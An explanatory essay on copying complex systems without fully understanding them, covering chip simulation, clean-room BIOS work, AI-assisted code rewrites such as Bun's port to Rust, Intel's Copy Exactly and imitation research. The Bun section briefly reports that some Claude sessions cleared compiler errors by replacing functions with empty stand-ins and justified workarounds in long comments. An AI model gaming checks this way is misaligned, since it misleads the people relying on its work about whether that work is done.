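The team needed to know a little more than how a transistor works, because the photographs didn't show which transistors were depletion transistors, the kind that Zilog used for its traps in the Z80. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) reports that the team inferred 1,018 of them from their positions in the circuit. This worked because the 6502's designers had used these transistors in a standard way, to hold a wire at a high voltage until another transistor pulled it low. The inference could have failed on a chip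 designed to deceive copyists.

A transistor-level model is also extremely slow. Even an optimized version that Jonas and Kording used ran at only 1,000 clock cycles a second, whereas the real chip ran at about a million, so one second of a game took more than a quarter of an hour to simulate.

### A copy with complete data and little understanding

Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the standard methods of neuroscience can reveal how a system processes information. This is hard to test on a brain because nobody knows the right answer, but engineers know how a 6502 works. It fetches and decodes instructions, moves numbers between registers, and adds them with circuits made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. If the methods worked, they should have led toward that description.

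The researchers treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as three behaviors of an animal. They had better access than any neuroscientist has to a brain. They had the complete wiring diagram, could interfere with any part, and could record every transistor and the voltage on every wire, which produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per simulated second.

In one experiment, the researchers disabled each transistor in turn, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of damage to a small part of the brain. They describe this as removing the transistor, but they actually forced it to stay on. They counted a game as lost if the console failed to draw the game's first picture. Of about 3,500 transistors, 1,565 made no difference when disabled, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one.

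Each of those 186 transistors belongs to some general-purpose circuit, such as an adder, that only one of the games needed while starting up. A researcher who didn't know what the chip was might mistake some of them for "Donkey Kong transistors". Another game would probably have produced a different list.

The other methods also found patterns that did little to explain how the chip works. The activity of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel, though none of the five examined had a direct role in setting it. Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. A method for inferring how regions influence one another got some connections right, such as the registers' effect on the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of arithmetic, but missed the accumulator's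 effect on the registers. When the researchers reduced all the activity to six underlying signals, some matched the chip's clock and one matched the signal for reading or writing memory. These are real parts of the design, but knowing about them doesn't explain how the chip adds two numbers.

The simulation could be so good while the explanation was so poor because a computer can run the model with just the rule for one transistor and the list of connections, working out each state from the last. Nobody has to have identified which transistors form an adder. To explain the chip, a person has to find such groups and work out what each contributes, and the recordings don't label them. The choice of games made this harder, because starting up a game uses many parts of the chip at once. Jonas and Kording thought they would have learned more from disabling transistors if they could have made the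 processor repeat a single operation.

Jonas and Kording themselves raise the objection that a processor is a poor stand-in for a brain. Brains are analog, and they work far more slowly than a processor but do vastly more in parallel. A typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor, and brains evolved, while a small team designed the 6502 in a few years. Jonas and Kording accept that these differences are a reason for caution, but they reply that brains, like processors, have rhythms and interacting modules, and they see little reason why the same methods should work better on brains. In several respects the chip should have been the easier case, since it is small, has only one basic kind of transistor, and does the same thing every time.

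The objection is partly valid for the experiment with disabled transistors, because a processor uses the same adder for every game, whereas parts of a brain may be more specialized. Damage to one of those parts may therefore reveal more about what it does. The researchers concede that studying what individual cells respond to is arguably better justified in brains for this reason, though they suspect the specialization is partly an illusion. Their results show that these methods can produce convincing patterns that explain almost nothing about a processor, but not that any particular finding about the brain is equally uninformative.

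Nothing was missing from the data, either. In a talk that Cox describes, the programmer Michael Steil used the same circuit to explain how the 6502 carries out its instructions, including some undocumented features. Steil could look for registers and decoders because engineers had long known that processors contain them. Jonas and Kording similarly say of their own attempt that they could have searched for adders if they had known at the start that a processor has them.

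## Can a program be rewritten faithfully with its tests as the guide?

An emulator lets people keep an old program as it is. A rewrite has to do what the old program did, including behavior that nobody documented.

Companies that wanted to sell IBM-compatible computers had this problem in the early 1980s. Every IBM Personal Computer contained a BIOS, about 8 kilobytes of code that started the machine and let other programs use the keyboard, screen and disks. IBM had published the code in a technical manual, but it was protected by copyright, and IBM sued companies it accused of copying it. A competitor could still sell a BIOS that did the same job if it wrote its own code.

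Phoenix Technologies created a BIOS compatible with the IBM PC by splitting its engineers into two groups, a method known as clean-room design. History of Information's *Phoenix Technologies Produces the First Commercially Available IBM PC Compatible ROM Bios* explains that engineers who had read IBM's code wrote specifications, and engineers who had never seen it wrote new code from them. For the second group, Phoenix looked for people who had programmed a Texas Instruments processor but not the Intel chip in IBM's machine, because they were unlikely to have seen IBM's code. Accounts differ on whether there was one such programmer or several. Phoenix also recorded the communications between the two groups in case it had to defend itself in court.

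The first group did most of the understanding. It had to work out what each routine did and which of its effects other programs could detect, such as the points where those programs called into the BIOS and the tables they read from it. The second group had to know how to program the processor, but not how IBM had solved any particular problem. If the first group left something out of the specification, the second could reproduce it only by luck. According to Kaypro Journal's *PC BIOS*, few of the BIOSes that early clone makers wrote themselves matched IBM's, and their computers had compatibility problems.

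### Why a faithful copy includes the bugs

Even a careful reader of the original code may not be able to tell which effects matter. According to Hyrum's law, a rule of thumb named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, once a system has enough users, every behavior they can observe will have somebody depending on it, whatever the documentation promises. A programmer can create such a dependency without meaning to. They try something, see that it works and move on, and the finished program now relies on the order of some results or the wording of an error message. *Speedy Gonzales* came to depend on a stray value in the Super Nintendo in much the same way.

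If a copier corrects a mistake that other programs rely on, those programs break. A faithful copy therefore has to be "bug-compatible", reproducing the original's mistakes at least wherever someone might depend on them.

*What's in a codebase?*, an essay from March 2026, argues that a product's code is its most faithful specification because it determines what users and engineers encounter. The essay connects this to the programmer Joel Spolsky's warning in 2000 that companies should never rewrite their software from scratch. A team that starts again from a design document loses whatever the document left out. Translating the old code line by line can preserve those details if the translation is accurate, but for a large program this used to take far too long.

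### Translating half a million lines

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in the programming language Zig. In May 2026 he used Anthropic's model Claude to translate it into another language, Rust, in 11 days. The Zig code had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, in 1,448 files.

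*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes in detail how Sumner did the rewrite. He has an interest in the result, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him. He also had a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, which other developers could not yet use.

Sumner wanted to get rid of memory bugs. In Zig, programmers have to write the instructions that release memory when the program has finished with it. Bun's programmers sometimes forgot to do this, or released memory that another part of the program was still using, which could cause a crash. Rust releases memory automatically, and its compiler, which turns code into something a computer can run, rejects many of these mistakes. Sumner wanted Bun to stay the same otherwise, so he asked for Rust that looked like a mechanical translation of the Zig and left improvements in style for later.

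Sumner began by spending about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each common pattern in Bun's Zig code into Rust. Claude turned the conversation into a porting guide. Rust also requires information about how long each piece of memory must last, which the Zig code often left unstated. Claude traced how the program used each field of every data structure and proposed how long that field's memory must last. Separate sessions of Claude checked the proposals and recorded the results in a table for later sessions to use. Sumner read the guide and the table himself.

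He then tried the method on three files. For each, one Claude session wrote the Rust, two others reviewed it, and a fourth made the corrections. When he extended this to all 1,448 files, the sessions began undoing one another's work within two minutes, so he prohibited the commands responsible. He eventually ran 64 sessions at once, which together wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute. At the end of this stage, which took about two days according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, none of the code worked yet.

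The reviewing sessions saw the new code but not the reasoning of the session that wrote it, and they were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the new code called a software library to close a connection. The library does this after a short delay, and by then Rust would have automatically released the memory involved. The library would then have used the released memory and released it a second time. The code compiled, but a reviewing session caught the error by considering when each step happens.

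Fixing the links between Bun's components then revealed about 16,000 compiler errors, which Sumner divided among the sessions. Some sessions got rid of errors by replacing the troublesome functions with empty stand-ins that did nothing. Others added long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and both problems stopped within a few hours. He generally handled mistakes by changing the instructions and letting Claude redo the work, instead of correcting the code by hand.

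After that, the tests were the guide. Bun's test suite is written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript that Bun runs, so the same tests work whatever language Bun itself is written in. Willison (2026), who writes a widely read blog about AI and programming, considers this a crucial reason the port was possible. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made 1,386,826 checks. At first 972 of the test files failed, and two days later only 23 did. On May 14 every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor that Bun supports. Sumner made sure that the tests were really running, tried some commands himself, and adopted the new code.

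The AI usage would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He says they would never have done it in practice, because Bun could not have gone that long without new features or bug fixes.

### What the tests missed

By July, Sumner knew of 19 bugs in the new version that the old one didn't have, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. Chip copiers had a similar problem when they used another company's masks in their own factory.

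One line of Bun's code added a file to a list and checked the result. In Zig, the line always ran. The Rust version used a kind of check that the compiler removes from the released version to save time, so the compiler also removed the step that added the file. Developers using Bun's test builds saw nothing wrong, but in the released version, a feature that updates a web page while a programmer edits it sometimes failed.

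Another regression illustrates Hyrum's law. Some text files store each character in two bytes. If such a file had an odd number of bytes, the old Bun ignored the last one, while the Rust version crashed. The team restored the old behavior, even though such a file is arguably damaged and a specification might well have allowed a program to reject it.

In a third case, Claude had left a temporary value of 64 in the code where the original used 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could track from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. The lower limit also exposed a mistake in the original Zig code that the team hadn't noticed and Claude had faithfully translated. The mistake now made Bun crash. Like the NEC engineers who reproduced Intel's two unconnected transistors, Claude had copied a fault that did no harm in the original.

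Unsurprisingly, more than a million checks missed these problems. People usually add a test when they build a feature or fix a bug, so the suite mainly covered mistakes that Bun's programmers had made or expected to make in Zig. They had little reason to test for mistakes someone might make when translating Zig into Rust.

A test can also fail when the copy is fine. One test gave Bun a file with 25,000 levels of nested brackets and expected an error message. Its purpose was to check that Bun reported an error instead of crashing when it ran out of memory. The Rust version needed less memory for each level, so it read the file successfully and failed the test. The team raised the number of levels to 200,000. A specification could have explained the test's purpose, but without one, somebody had to recognize it.

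Changes like this made some people suspicious. In an exchange with xiphias2 on the discussion site Hacker News, Sumner denied that he had made the tests pass by changing them. He said the port had deleted no test files and removed no checks from existing tests. It had changed 28 test files, mostly by adding new tests.

Widespread use is a different kind of check. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has run on the Rust version since June 17, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed, except that it started 10 percent faster on Linux. The team also fed random files to the parts of Bun that read code and data about 100 billion times, which led to around 15 proposed fixes. Willison notes that the Rust version had become the standard one by late August. Sumner counted 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes, though the team made some of those fixes after the port.

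### How much did the port achieve?

Rust programmers can mark a piece of code as "unsafe", which lets it do things the compiler can't verify, such as using a memory address that came from a program in another language. *Agent-Driven Codebase Rewrites* (2026) reports that people counted 13,365 unsafe blocks soon after the port, and calls the port a cautionary tale about what passing tests proves. Sumner gave a similar figure in July, about 13,000, but points out that the blocks cover only about 4 percent of the code and that 78 percent of them are a single line. Bun will always need some unsafe blocks because it relies on C and C++ libraries. But the guarantees that motivated the port are weaker wherever these blocks appear.

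Another complaint is that the job is unfinished. In a thread on Ziggit, a forum for Zig programmers, one participant argued that a traditional rewrite would by now have produced Rust in the style that experienced Rust programmers use, whereas Bun has Rust in the style of Zig and will need more work to improve it. That is fair, and Sumner himself says the team still has to do this work. But the resemblance to the old code made the translation easier to check, and it helps programmers who knew that code find their way around the new version.

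Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, is harsher about the engineering. *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026) recalls that Sumner used to take on problems he wasn't yet equipped to solve, with mediocre results, though Kelley thinks this is a good way to learn. If that explains Bun's memory bugs, better Zig code might have made the port unnecessary. Sumner also says that other Zig users don't have these bugs, but he blames Bun's unusual mixture of manual and automatic memory management. Both explanations concern why Bun needed repair and provide little evidence of how accurately Claude translated it. *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the port as careful engineering, citing the trial run, the reviews and the gradual progress from compiler errors to the full set of tests.

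Some people thought the task was easy because Claude always had the original to compare against. Paul Dix, whom Willison quotes, replied that this understates the result, and that if someone builds a good way of checking very complex software, AI can refine it until it works. Both points seem right. Claude did not have to decide what Bun should do, which is a large part of designing software, but it still had to make a million lines of new code work together.

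### Replacing one component at a time

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, took a more gradual approach in 2026 when it rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot coding agent. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that Microsoft engineer Stephen Toub led the conversion from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. Toub said the work took around $120,000 in AI usage and three weeks of his own time, and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, he writes that nobody could have afforded a rewrite of this size before AI agents.

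Sumner had translated everything at once because a gradual port requires temporary code to connect the old and new parts. Toub's team accepted that extra work and replaced one component at a time. They released 135 versions along the way, so customers were using the new parts long before the last one was ready. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 sets of changes, which the team checked with automated tests and human review. If something broke, they could start by looking at the component they had just replaced. Sumner couldn't narrow his search this way because every line was new.

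GitHub advertised the project as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, says this is true only in a narrow sense, because colleagues reviewed the changes and built the parts that connect the software to other programming languages. Even so, no person read all 800,000 lines.

Engineer's Codex argues that rewriting suits AI agents because the existing program acts as a specification. But it adds that agents tend to miss the old system's hidden behavior, which users will depend on, according to Hyrum's law.

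### A compiler checked against another compiler

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, gave Claude less to work from. In an experiment in early 2026, 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the language C. They had no internet access and no source code to translate, but they had test suites and GCC, an existing compiler that programmers have used for decades. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, reports that in two weeks they produced 100,000 lines of Rust for just under $20,000. (That is about 20 cents a line. The Bun and GitHub projects cost roughly 15 cents for each line of new code, not counting anyone's salary.)

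The test suites worked well as a guide while hundreds of independent tests were failing, because each agent could work on a different one. The agents then tried to compile Linux, an operating system with thousands of files, and got stuck. This gave them only a single pass-or-fail result, so all 16 agents kept finding the same bug and overwriting one another's fixes.

Carlini solved this by using GCC as a reference. A program compiled most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting system ran, Claude's compiler had compiled its files correctly. If not, the program recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again, until it had narrowed down the fault. Different agents could then work on different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and these needed another round of tests.

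The agents' compiler had to produce instructions that did the same job as GCC's, but they did not have to be the same instructions, and the agents did not have to understand how GCC works. The compiler can build a working version of Linux and passes 99 percent of the tests in most compiler test suites, including one made for GCC. But the programs it produces run slower than those GCC produces with optimization turned off. It also can't produce compact enough code for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, so GCC compiles the code for that stage.

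Carlini calls this a clean-room implementation, but it would not have met the standard of Phoenix, which wanted programmers who had never seen the original. Claude had learned from a vast amount of public text and code. Chris Lattner, who created the Clang compiler, reviewed the project for Modular and found detailed knowledge of existing compilers in its design documents. He saw nothing wrong with that, having learned from GCC while building Clang, and compared the result to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. The experiment shows that Claude could build a compiler with tests and a reference to check against, but not that these would be enough for someone who knew nothing about compilers.

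### Who understood the new code?

Sumner read much of the new Bun next to the original, but not every line. He spent more of his effort checking that the reviewing sessions caught real differences and that the other sessions followed the guide. He knew the original well because he had written its first version. Carlini knew much less about the new compiler's code and spent most of the project improving the tests. Carlini found that the tests had to be nearly perfect, because otherwise Claude would solve the wrong problem. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini had to add stricter checks.

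Access to the source code made up for some gaps in the tests. When Claude translated a line of Bun that no test covered, the original still showed what the line should do. The agents writing the compiler had no original code to consult, so when the tests didn't cover something, they had to rely on their general knowledge of C or on comparisons with GCC.

Passing the tests therefore means something different in each case, and it doesn't prove in either case that the program is correct or secure. Bun's team carried out 11 rounds of security review after adopting code that had already passed every test. Carlini, who used to look for security holes in companies' products, warns that it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done, and worries about programmers releasing software they have never personally verified.

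Many organizations would like to port much older software the way Sumner ported Bun. A Microsoft job advertisement set a goal of one engineer translating a million lines of code in a month, which *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* calls dangerously naive as a promise to governments and banks. The Bun port went faster than that, but Bun had an unusually thorough set of tests that worked in any language, and its original author supervised the job. A bank may have neither for a payroll system from the 1980s. It could record what the old system does and use the recordings as tests, but there might be nobody left who knows which of those results the bank needs and which are mistakes.

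## How do people and organizations copy practices they cannot explain?

The bank with the old payroll system could at least record what the program does. Many organizations want to copy something less explicit, such as how a good factory or restaurant works. They can watch it and question the people who run it, but those people may not know which of their actions produce the results. Business strategy researchers call this causal ambiguity. As Bengtsson and Lindkvist explain, Reed and DeFillippi argued in 1990 that it protects successful companies from imitators, since a rival who can't tell which actions led to success doesn't know what to copy.

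A company that wants to copy its own practices also faces causal ambiguity, and one answer is to copy more than seems necessary. Suppose a detail has a 1 percent chance of mattering, and getting it wrong would cost $10 million if it does. The expected loss from ignoring it is $100,000, so copying it makes sense whenever doing so costs less than that.

### A factory copied down to the bends in its pipes

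Even Intel had trouble copying a manufacturing process from one of its own factories to another. It developed each new process on one production line and then transferred it to others, whose engineers bought newer equipment or improved the recipes. For chips whose smallest features were 1 micrometer wide, the second and third factories needed several months of emergency work to catch up with the first. In the next generation, a reliability problem delayed a new factory by three months, and matching the original line's output of working chips took about a year.

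Details that engineers used to ignore, including barometric pressure and the temperature of the rinsing water, had begun to affect the chips. In one case the length of a cooling hose had a catastrophic effect. These details also interact, so if a factory makes ten changes and its chips come out badly, engineers may have to consider up to 2^10, or 1,024, combinations to find the cause.

Intel responded with a method called Copy Exactly. A new factory had to copy everything that might affect the process, unless this was physically impossible or a change would bring an overwhelming benefit. In STVP's *Copy Exactly* (2024), a transcript from Stanford University's entrepreneurship program, an Intel executive recalls agreeing to colleagues' request for a vote on the idea, but claiming 22 votes in a room of 21 people. Intel's factories ended up with the same equipment and recipes, and even the same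 paint and floor tiles.

Some engineers asked whether they could use a different pump, with fewer bends in its vacuum line, if it produced the same pressure. Intel refused because the two pumps might match under ideal conditions but behave differently as they aged or as their surroundings changed. Intel hoped that copying the parts would cover conditions nobody had tested.

Intel checked each copy at four levels. Engineers compared the gas flows, temperatures and other inputs, then the result of each step, such as the thickness of a film, then small test structures on the wafer, and finally the finished chips. If something didn't match, they had to find out why and couldn't adjust another setting to compensate, because that might disrupt something nobody was measuring.

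The first two factories to use the method produced as many working chips per wafer as the original line. When a subtle fault appeared in the chips' metal lines, engineers checked the few known differences between the factories, looked for copying errors, and within a week traced the fault to a typing mistake in a recipe. Intel thought this would have taken many weeks under the old approach. These results come from Intel and compare one generation of chips with another, so they can't show how much of the improvement was due to exact copying. But the typing mistake does show how exact copying makes faults easier to trace, because engineers have fewer differences to check.

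Copy Exactly allowed improvements. An engineer with a better idea could test it, but all the factories then had to adopt it together, normally within a week. The method let factories run a process without knowing everything that made it work, but Intel warned against using it while developing a new process, because development requires people to try things.

### When to start changing the copy

*Replication as Strategy* (Winter and Szulanski, 2001) applies a similar idea to companies that open many similar outlets. Winter and Szulanski argue that such a company has to explore to find out what its formula is before it stabilizes the business model and copies it on a large scale, whereas people tend to regard the company as exploiting a simple formula. They call the knowledge of which features are worth copying the "Arrow core", after the economist Kenneth Arrow. A company can't be sure it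 has this knowledge, so it can use a successful outlet as a template and copy it closely before adapting anything.

Like a program's code, a working outlet includes details that nobody thought to write down. Managers can also compare a struggling copy with the original. If they change the original's practices while copying them, they can't tell whether poor sales are due to the change, the location or a mistake in the copying.

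IKEA seems to have succeeded without following this advice. *Tracking a Moving Arrow Core* (2009), a blog post about a study by Anna Jonsson and a colleague, says that the company never adopted the rigid sequence of perfecting a template, freezing it and copying it. A furniture store can probably survive more variation than a chip factory, because managers can see when sofas are badly arranged and move them. Engineers at a chip factory may not discover a bad setting until it has ruined many wafers.

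### Why a few errors can spoil a copy

Rivkin (2000), in *Imitation of Complex Strategies*, used a mathematical model to examine why rivals fail to copy a strategy they can see. The model leaves out the usual barriers, such as scarce resources, so any difficulty in copying comes from the strategy's complexity. A strategy consists of N decisions, each with two options. Each decision's contribution to the strategy's value depends on the option chosen and on K other decisions. For example, a short menu may be profitable only if the restaurant also has a small kitchen and low prices.

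If c_i is the contribution of decision i, the payoff of the whole strategy is the average:

V = (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_N) / N.

The model assigns each contribution c_i a random value between 0 and 1 for every combination of that decision and the K others that affect it. If K is 0, getting one decision wrong changes only that decision's contribution. If K is 5, it also changes the contributions of the decisions that depend on that one, about five on average. With 40 decisions and K at its maximum of 39, one error gives all 40 contributions new random values, so a copier who gets 39 decisions right does no better, on average, than someone who chose every option at random.

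Small errors are hard to avoid. If a rival copies each of the 40 decisions correctly 95 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting them all right is 0.95^40, or about 13 percent. (Dijkstra used the same formula for programs.) On average, the rival makes two errors. These hardly matter when K is 0, but when K is 5 they can disturb about 12 of the 40 contributions.

Interactions also make the errors harder to repair. If K is 0, the rival can change one decision at a time, keep every change that helps, and eventually reach the best strategy. With more interactions, correcting one error may make things worse until the rival also corrects another. A rival who keeps only the changes that help immediately can get stuck with a mediocre strategy that no single change improves.

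*Reproducing Knowledge* (Rivkin, 2001) compares a company copying its own strategy with a rival copying it from outside. Both can copy a simple strategy, and both struggle with a very intricate one. At moderate complexity, the company can succeed where the rival fails if it has better information about the original. For example, if a strategy involves 40 decisions and the company gets each one right 99 percent of the time, it has a 67 percent chance of a perfect copy. A rival that gets each one right about 95 percent of the time has a 13 percent chance.

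The model explains how a small difference in information can become a large difference in results, but it can't predict the odds of successfully copying a real company, because real decisions don't interact at random. Companies often organize their work so that a mistake in one department has little effect on the others, which makes them easier to copy than the model suggests.

### A wheel that improved faster than people's understanding

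An organization can also improve a practice it doesn't understand, by trying variations and keeping the ones that work. *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a wheel that rolled about a meter down a sloping track. Each of the wheel's four spokes had a weight that could go in any of 12 positions, which allowed 20,736 arrangements. The wheel's speed depended on how close the weights were to the axle and on where its center of mass was at the start.

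The participants were students in Lille, arranged in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster and could see the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Each student then took a test of how well they understood the wheel, predicting which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

The wheel's average speed rose from 123.6 meters an hour for the first students in the chains to 145.7 for the fifth, closing nearly three quarters of the gap to the highest possible speed of about 154. Scores on the test did not improve, averaging 4.6 out of 10 for the first students and 4.5 for the last.

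In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory of what made the wheel fast, but the wheels improved at about the same rate. Most of the theories were incomplete or irrelevant, and an incomplete one could narrow what the next student tried. Students who inherited a theory about keeping the weights close to the axle mostly built balanced wheels. They then did better on test questions about the weights' distance from the axle but worse on questions about the center of mass.

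Psychologists in Lyon doubted the test. According to *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, an account by one of them, the test let students answer that there was "no difference" between two wheels, but that answer was never correct. Students who expected each of the three answers to be correct equally often would have lost about a third of the points. When the Lyon group rebuilt the wheel, removed that option, and wrote a longer test, understanding did increase along the chains.

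In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024), a third group, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, repeated the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg. The participants' wheels also got faster. Scores on the original questions, without the "no difference" option, rose only slightly and were unrelated to speed. But the written theories improved over the first four generations, and people with better theories built faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues argue that the test measured the wrong skill, since participants practiced building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them.

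The improvement in speed seems solid, since all three groups found it. The claim that understanding didn't grow is much weaker. The students also started with useful intuitions. Olivier Morin, a researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, pointed out that they didn't tinker at random, which Derex and colleagues had also noticed. The experiments show that people can get close to the best design with a partial and sometimes wrong idea of why it works. However, a computer told the students the speed after every attempt, and imitators often lack that kind of feedback.

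### Children who copied useless steps

Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, studied what learners do when a demonstration includes steps that achieve nothing. (In this field, "emulation" means reaching the same result by one's own method.) An adult pushed a stick into a hole in the top of a box, where it only hit a barrier, and then used it to pull a reward out through a hole in the front. One version of the box was opaque, and the other was transparent so learners could see that the first step was useless.

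The 12 chimpanzees, who lived in a sanctuary in Uganda, seem to have used this information. Those who started with the opaque box put the stick in the useless hole in a median of 59 percent of their insertions, which fell to 6 percent with the transparent box. Those who started with the transparent box mostly ignored the useless hole, and continued to ignore it with the opaque box.

The 16 children, aged three and four, copied the useless step with both boxes. Those who started with the opaque box used the top hole 71 percent of the time, and 80 percent of the time once they could see inside. They did this even though the experimenter had told them to get the sticker however they liked and had left the room.

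Horner and Whiten doubt that the children failed to understand the box, because other experiments show that children of this age can recognize irrelevant actions. They suggest that the children paid more attention to what the adult did and assumed it was deliberate. In an earlier study, three-year-olds left out an irrelevant action when the demonstrator said "Oops" after it.

Adults also copy useless steps, and *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* reports that they do so more faithfully than preschool children. *Social Learning in the Real-World* found that both children and adults copied useless steps when they didn't know they were in an experiment. It considers the explanation that people may copy everything first and drop the useless parts later. Others think people copy to belong to a group. The habit may also depend on culture. *Cultural Variation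 in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu* (Berl and Hewlett, 2015) points out that the non-Western groups in earlier studies had long been in close contact with Western cultures. It compared hunter-gatherers and farmers in the Congo Basin who had much less contact with them.

It makes sense for a child who can't see inside the box to copy everything, because an extra poke takes only a second and skipping a necessary step means no sticker. That doesn't explain why children also copied the poke on the transparent box, where they could see that it did nothing. They may have been following a habit that usually works, or treating the demonstration as the proper way to open the box.

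### Did anyone need to know why manioc is safe?

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that such faith in tradition can save lives. His best-known example, in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), is manioc, or cassava, a root whose more toxic varieties contain cyanide. The Tukanoans of the northwest Amazon make it safe by scraping, grating, washing and boiling it, then letting the solid part sit for about two days before baking it. Women spend about a quarter of their day on this work.

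Boiling removes the bitterness and most of the poison. The remaining poison can cause goiter and nerve damage, but only after years, so a person who skipped the wait would notice nothing wrong at first and might conclude that waiting was a waste of time. Henrich infers that people kept this last step because they trusted what their ancestors did over their own judgment.

In *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, Morin and the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier suggest a simpler reason for waiting. They asked Darna Dufour, whose cyanide measurements Henrich relied on, whether waiting changed the bread. Dufour replied that it gave the bread a more sourdough taste and a texture people preferred. The laborious early steps also have obvious benefits, since they prevent immediate sickness and remove the bitterness. On this view, the Tukanoans had good reasons for every step, though not the reasons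 a chemist would give.

Mercier and Morin concede that the preference may be a product of tradition, because people learn to like the bread they grow up with. They propose asking people from several cultures to taste both kinds. If everyone preferred the bread from rested manioc, Henrich would still be right that the Tukanoans had a safe food without knowing the chemistry. But the case would no longer show that people follow a time-consuming step on faith alone, because the cook could tell from the taste that the wait had worked, just as the students could tell from the computer how fast their wheels were.

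### Copying the outward form

A practice can also spread when nobody checks whether it works. Suppose a hospital adopts another hospital's surgical checklist, but its staff fill it in after the operation. The managers may be satisfied anyway, whether or not patients benefit, because regulators expect a checklist or because respected hospitals have one. *A contingency perspective on imitation strategies* (Posen et al., 2020) notes that researchers have more often studied why firms imitate one another than whether imitation improves performance.

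The hospital could find its mistake by counting complications before and after it introduced the checklist. Intel counted working chips, so a factory that only looked right would have failed the comparison. Counting the wrong thing can be as bad as not counting, because people then copy whatever appears to succeed. AI agents can learn to cheat from one another in the same way.

The hospital's copy was also incomplete. A visitor can copy the form more easily than the habit of stopping before the first cut, or the understanding that a nurse is allowed to interrupt a surgeon. Intel sent engineers from the original line and the new one to inspect both lines, because people who work on a line every day may no longer notice what they do.

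A complete copy that works can still fail when its surroundings change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people who copy a technique without understanding it may keep succeeding while the situation stays the same, but often need to know why it worked to adapt it. Gupta, Hoopes and Knott argue in *Redesigning routines for replication* that firms entering completely new conditions can't rely on an exact copy, but the redesign they studied also failed.

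A reader's comment on Mercier and Morin's essay quotes the physician Hans Rosling's account of a 1981 epidemic of paralysis in an African region where people lived on cassava. Everyone knew that the roots needed three days of processing, and people followed the rule so reliably that nobody had heard of anyone being poisoned. Then a harvest failed across the country, and the government offered the highest price ever for processed cassava. Poor farmers sold everything they had, came home hungry, and ate the roots straight from the fields.

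## Could a brain be copied without a theory of how it thinks?

Hanson's proposal, whole brain emulation, is to scan a particular brain and run models of its cells together on a computer. This approach copies the brain's parts because nobody has a recipe for making a brain, as people do for processing cassava, whether or not they know the chemistry behind it.

Hanson wants to know whether machines could replace people in most jobs, and for that purpose he thinks a copy that worked like a person on mild drugs would be good enough. Someone who hoped to live on as a copy would presumably want a closer match.

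### A machine without a specification

In January 2011, after Hanson described this plan on the podcast EconTalk, the writer Timothy B. Lee argued in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain* that it could never work. He wrote that emulators are possible because people build computers to a specification that defines which details matter. An emulator reproduces those details and ignores the rest. Nobody designed the brain, so anyone modeling it has to guess what to leave out, and some guesses will be wrong. Lee expected small errors in the model of each nerve cell to grow, as they do in a weather forecast, until the copy no longer behaved like the original.

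Lee is right that the brain has no specification, but people have copied machines with less of a specification than he assumed they needed. Nobody had a complete description of the Super Nintendo, and the people who traced the 6502 ran games on their model without a list of what its instructions did. It helped both groups that digital machines tolerate small errors, so a slightly high voltage still counts as a 1. To rule out brain emulation, Lee needed to show that brains have no comparable tolerance, and their lack of a designer doesn't show that.

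The comparison with weather is weaker. A commenter called Pender pointed out that a forecaster has to predict the weather on a particular day, whereas an emulated brain only has to behave like some intelligent person. Weather models keep producing plausible weather long after they stop matching the actual weather. Lee later conceded that readers had largely good reasons for disliking the example.

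### Do brains keep their signals separate?

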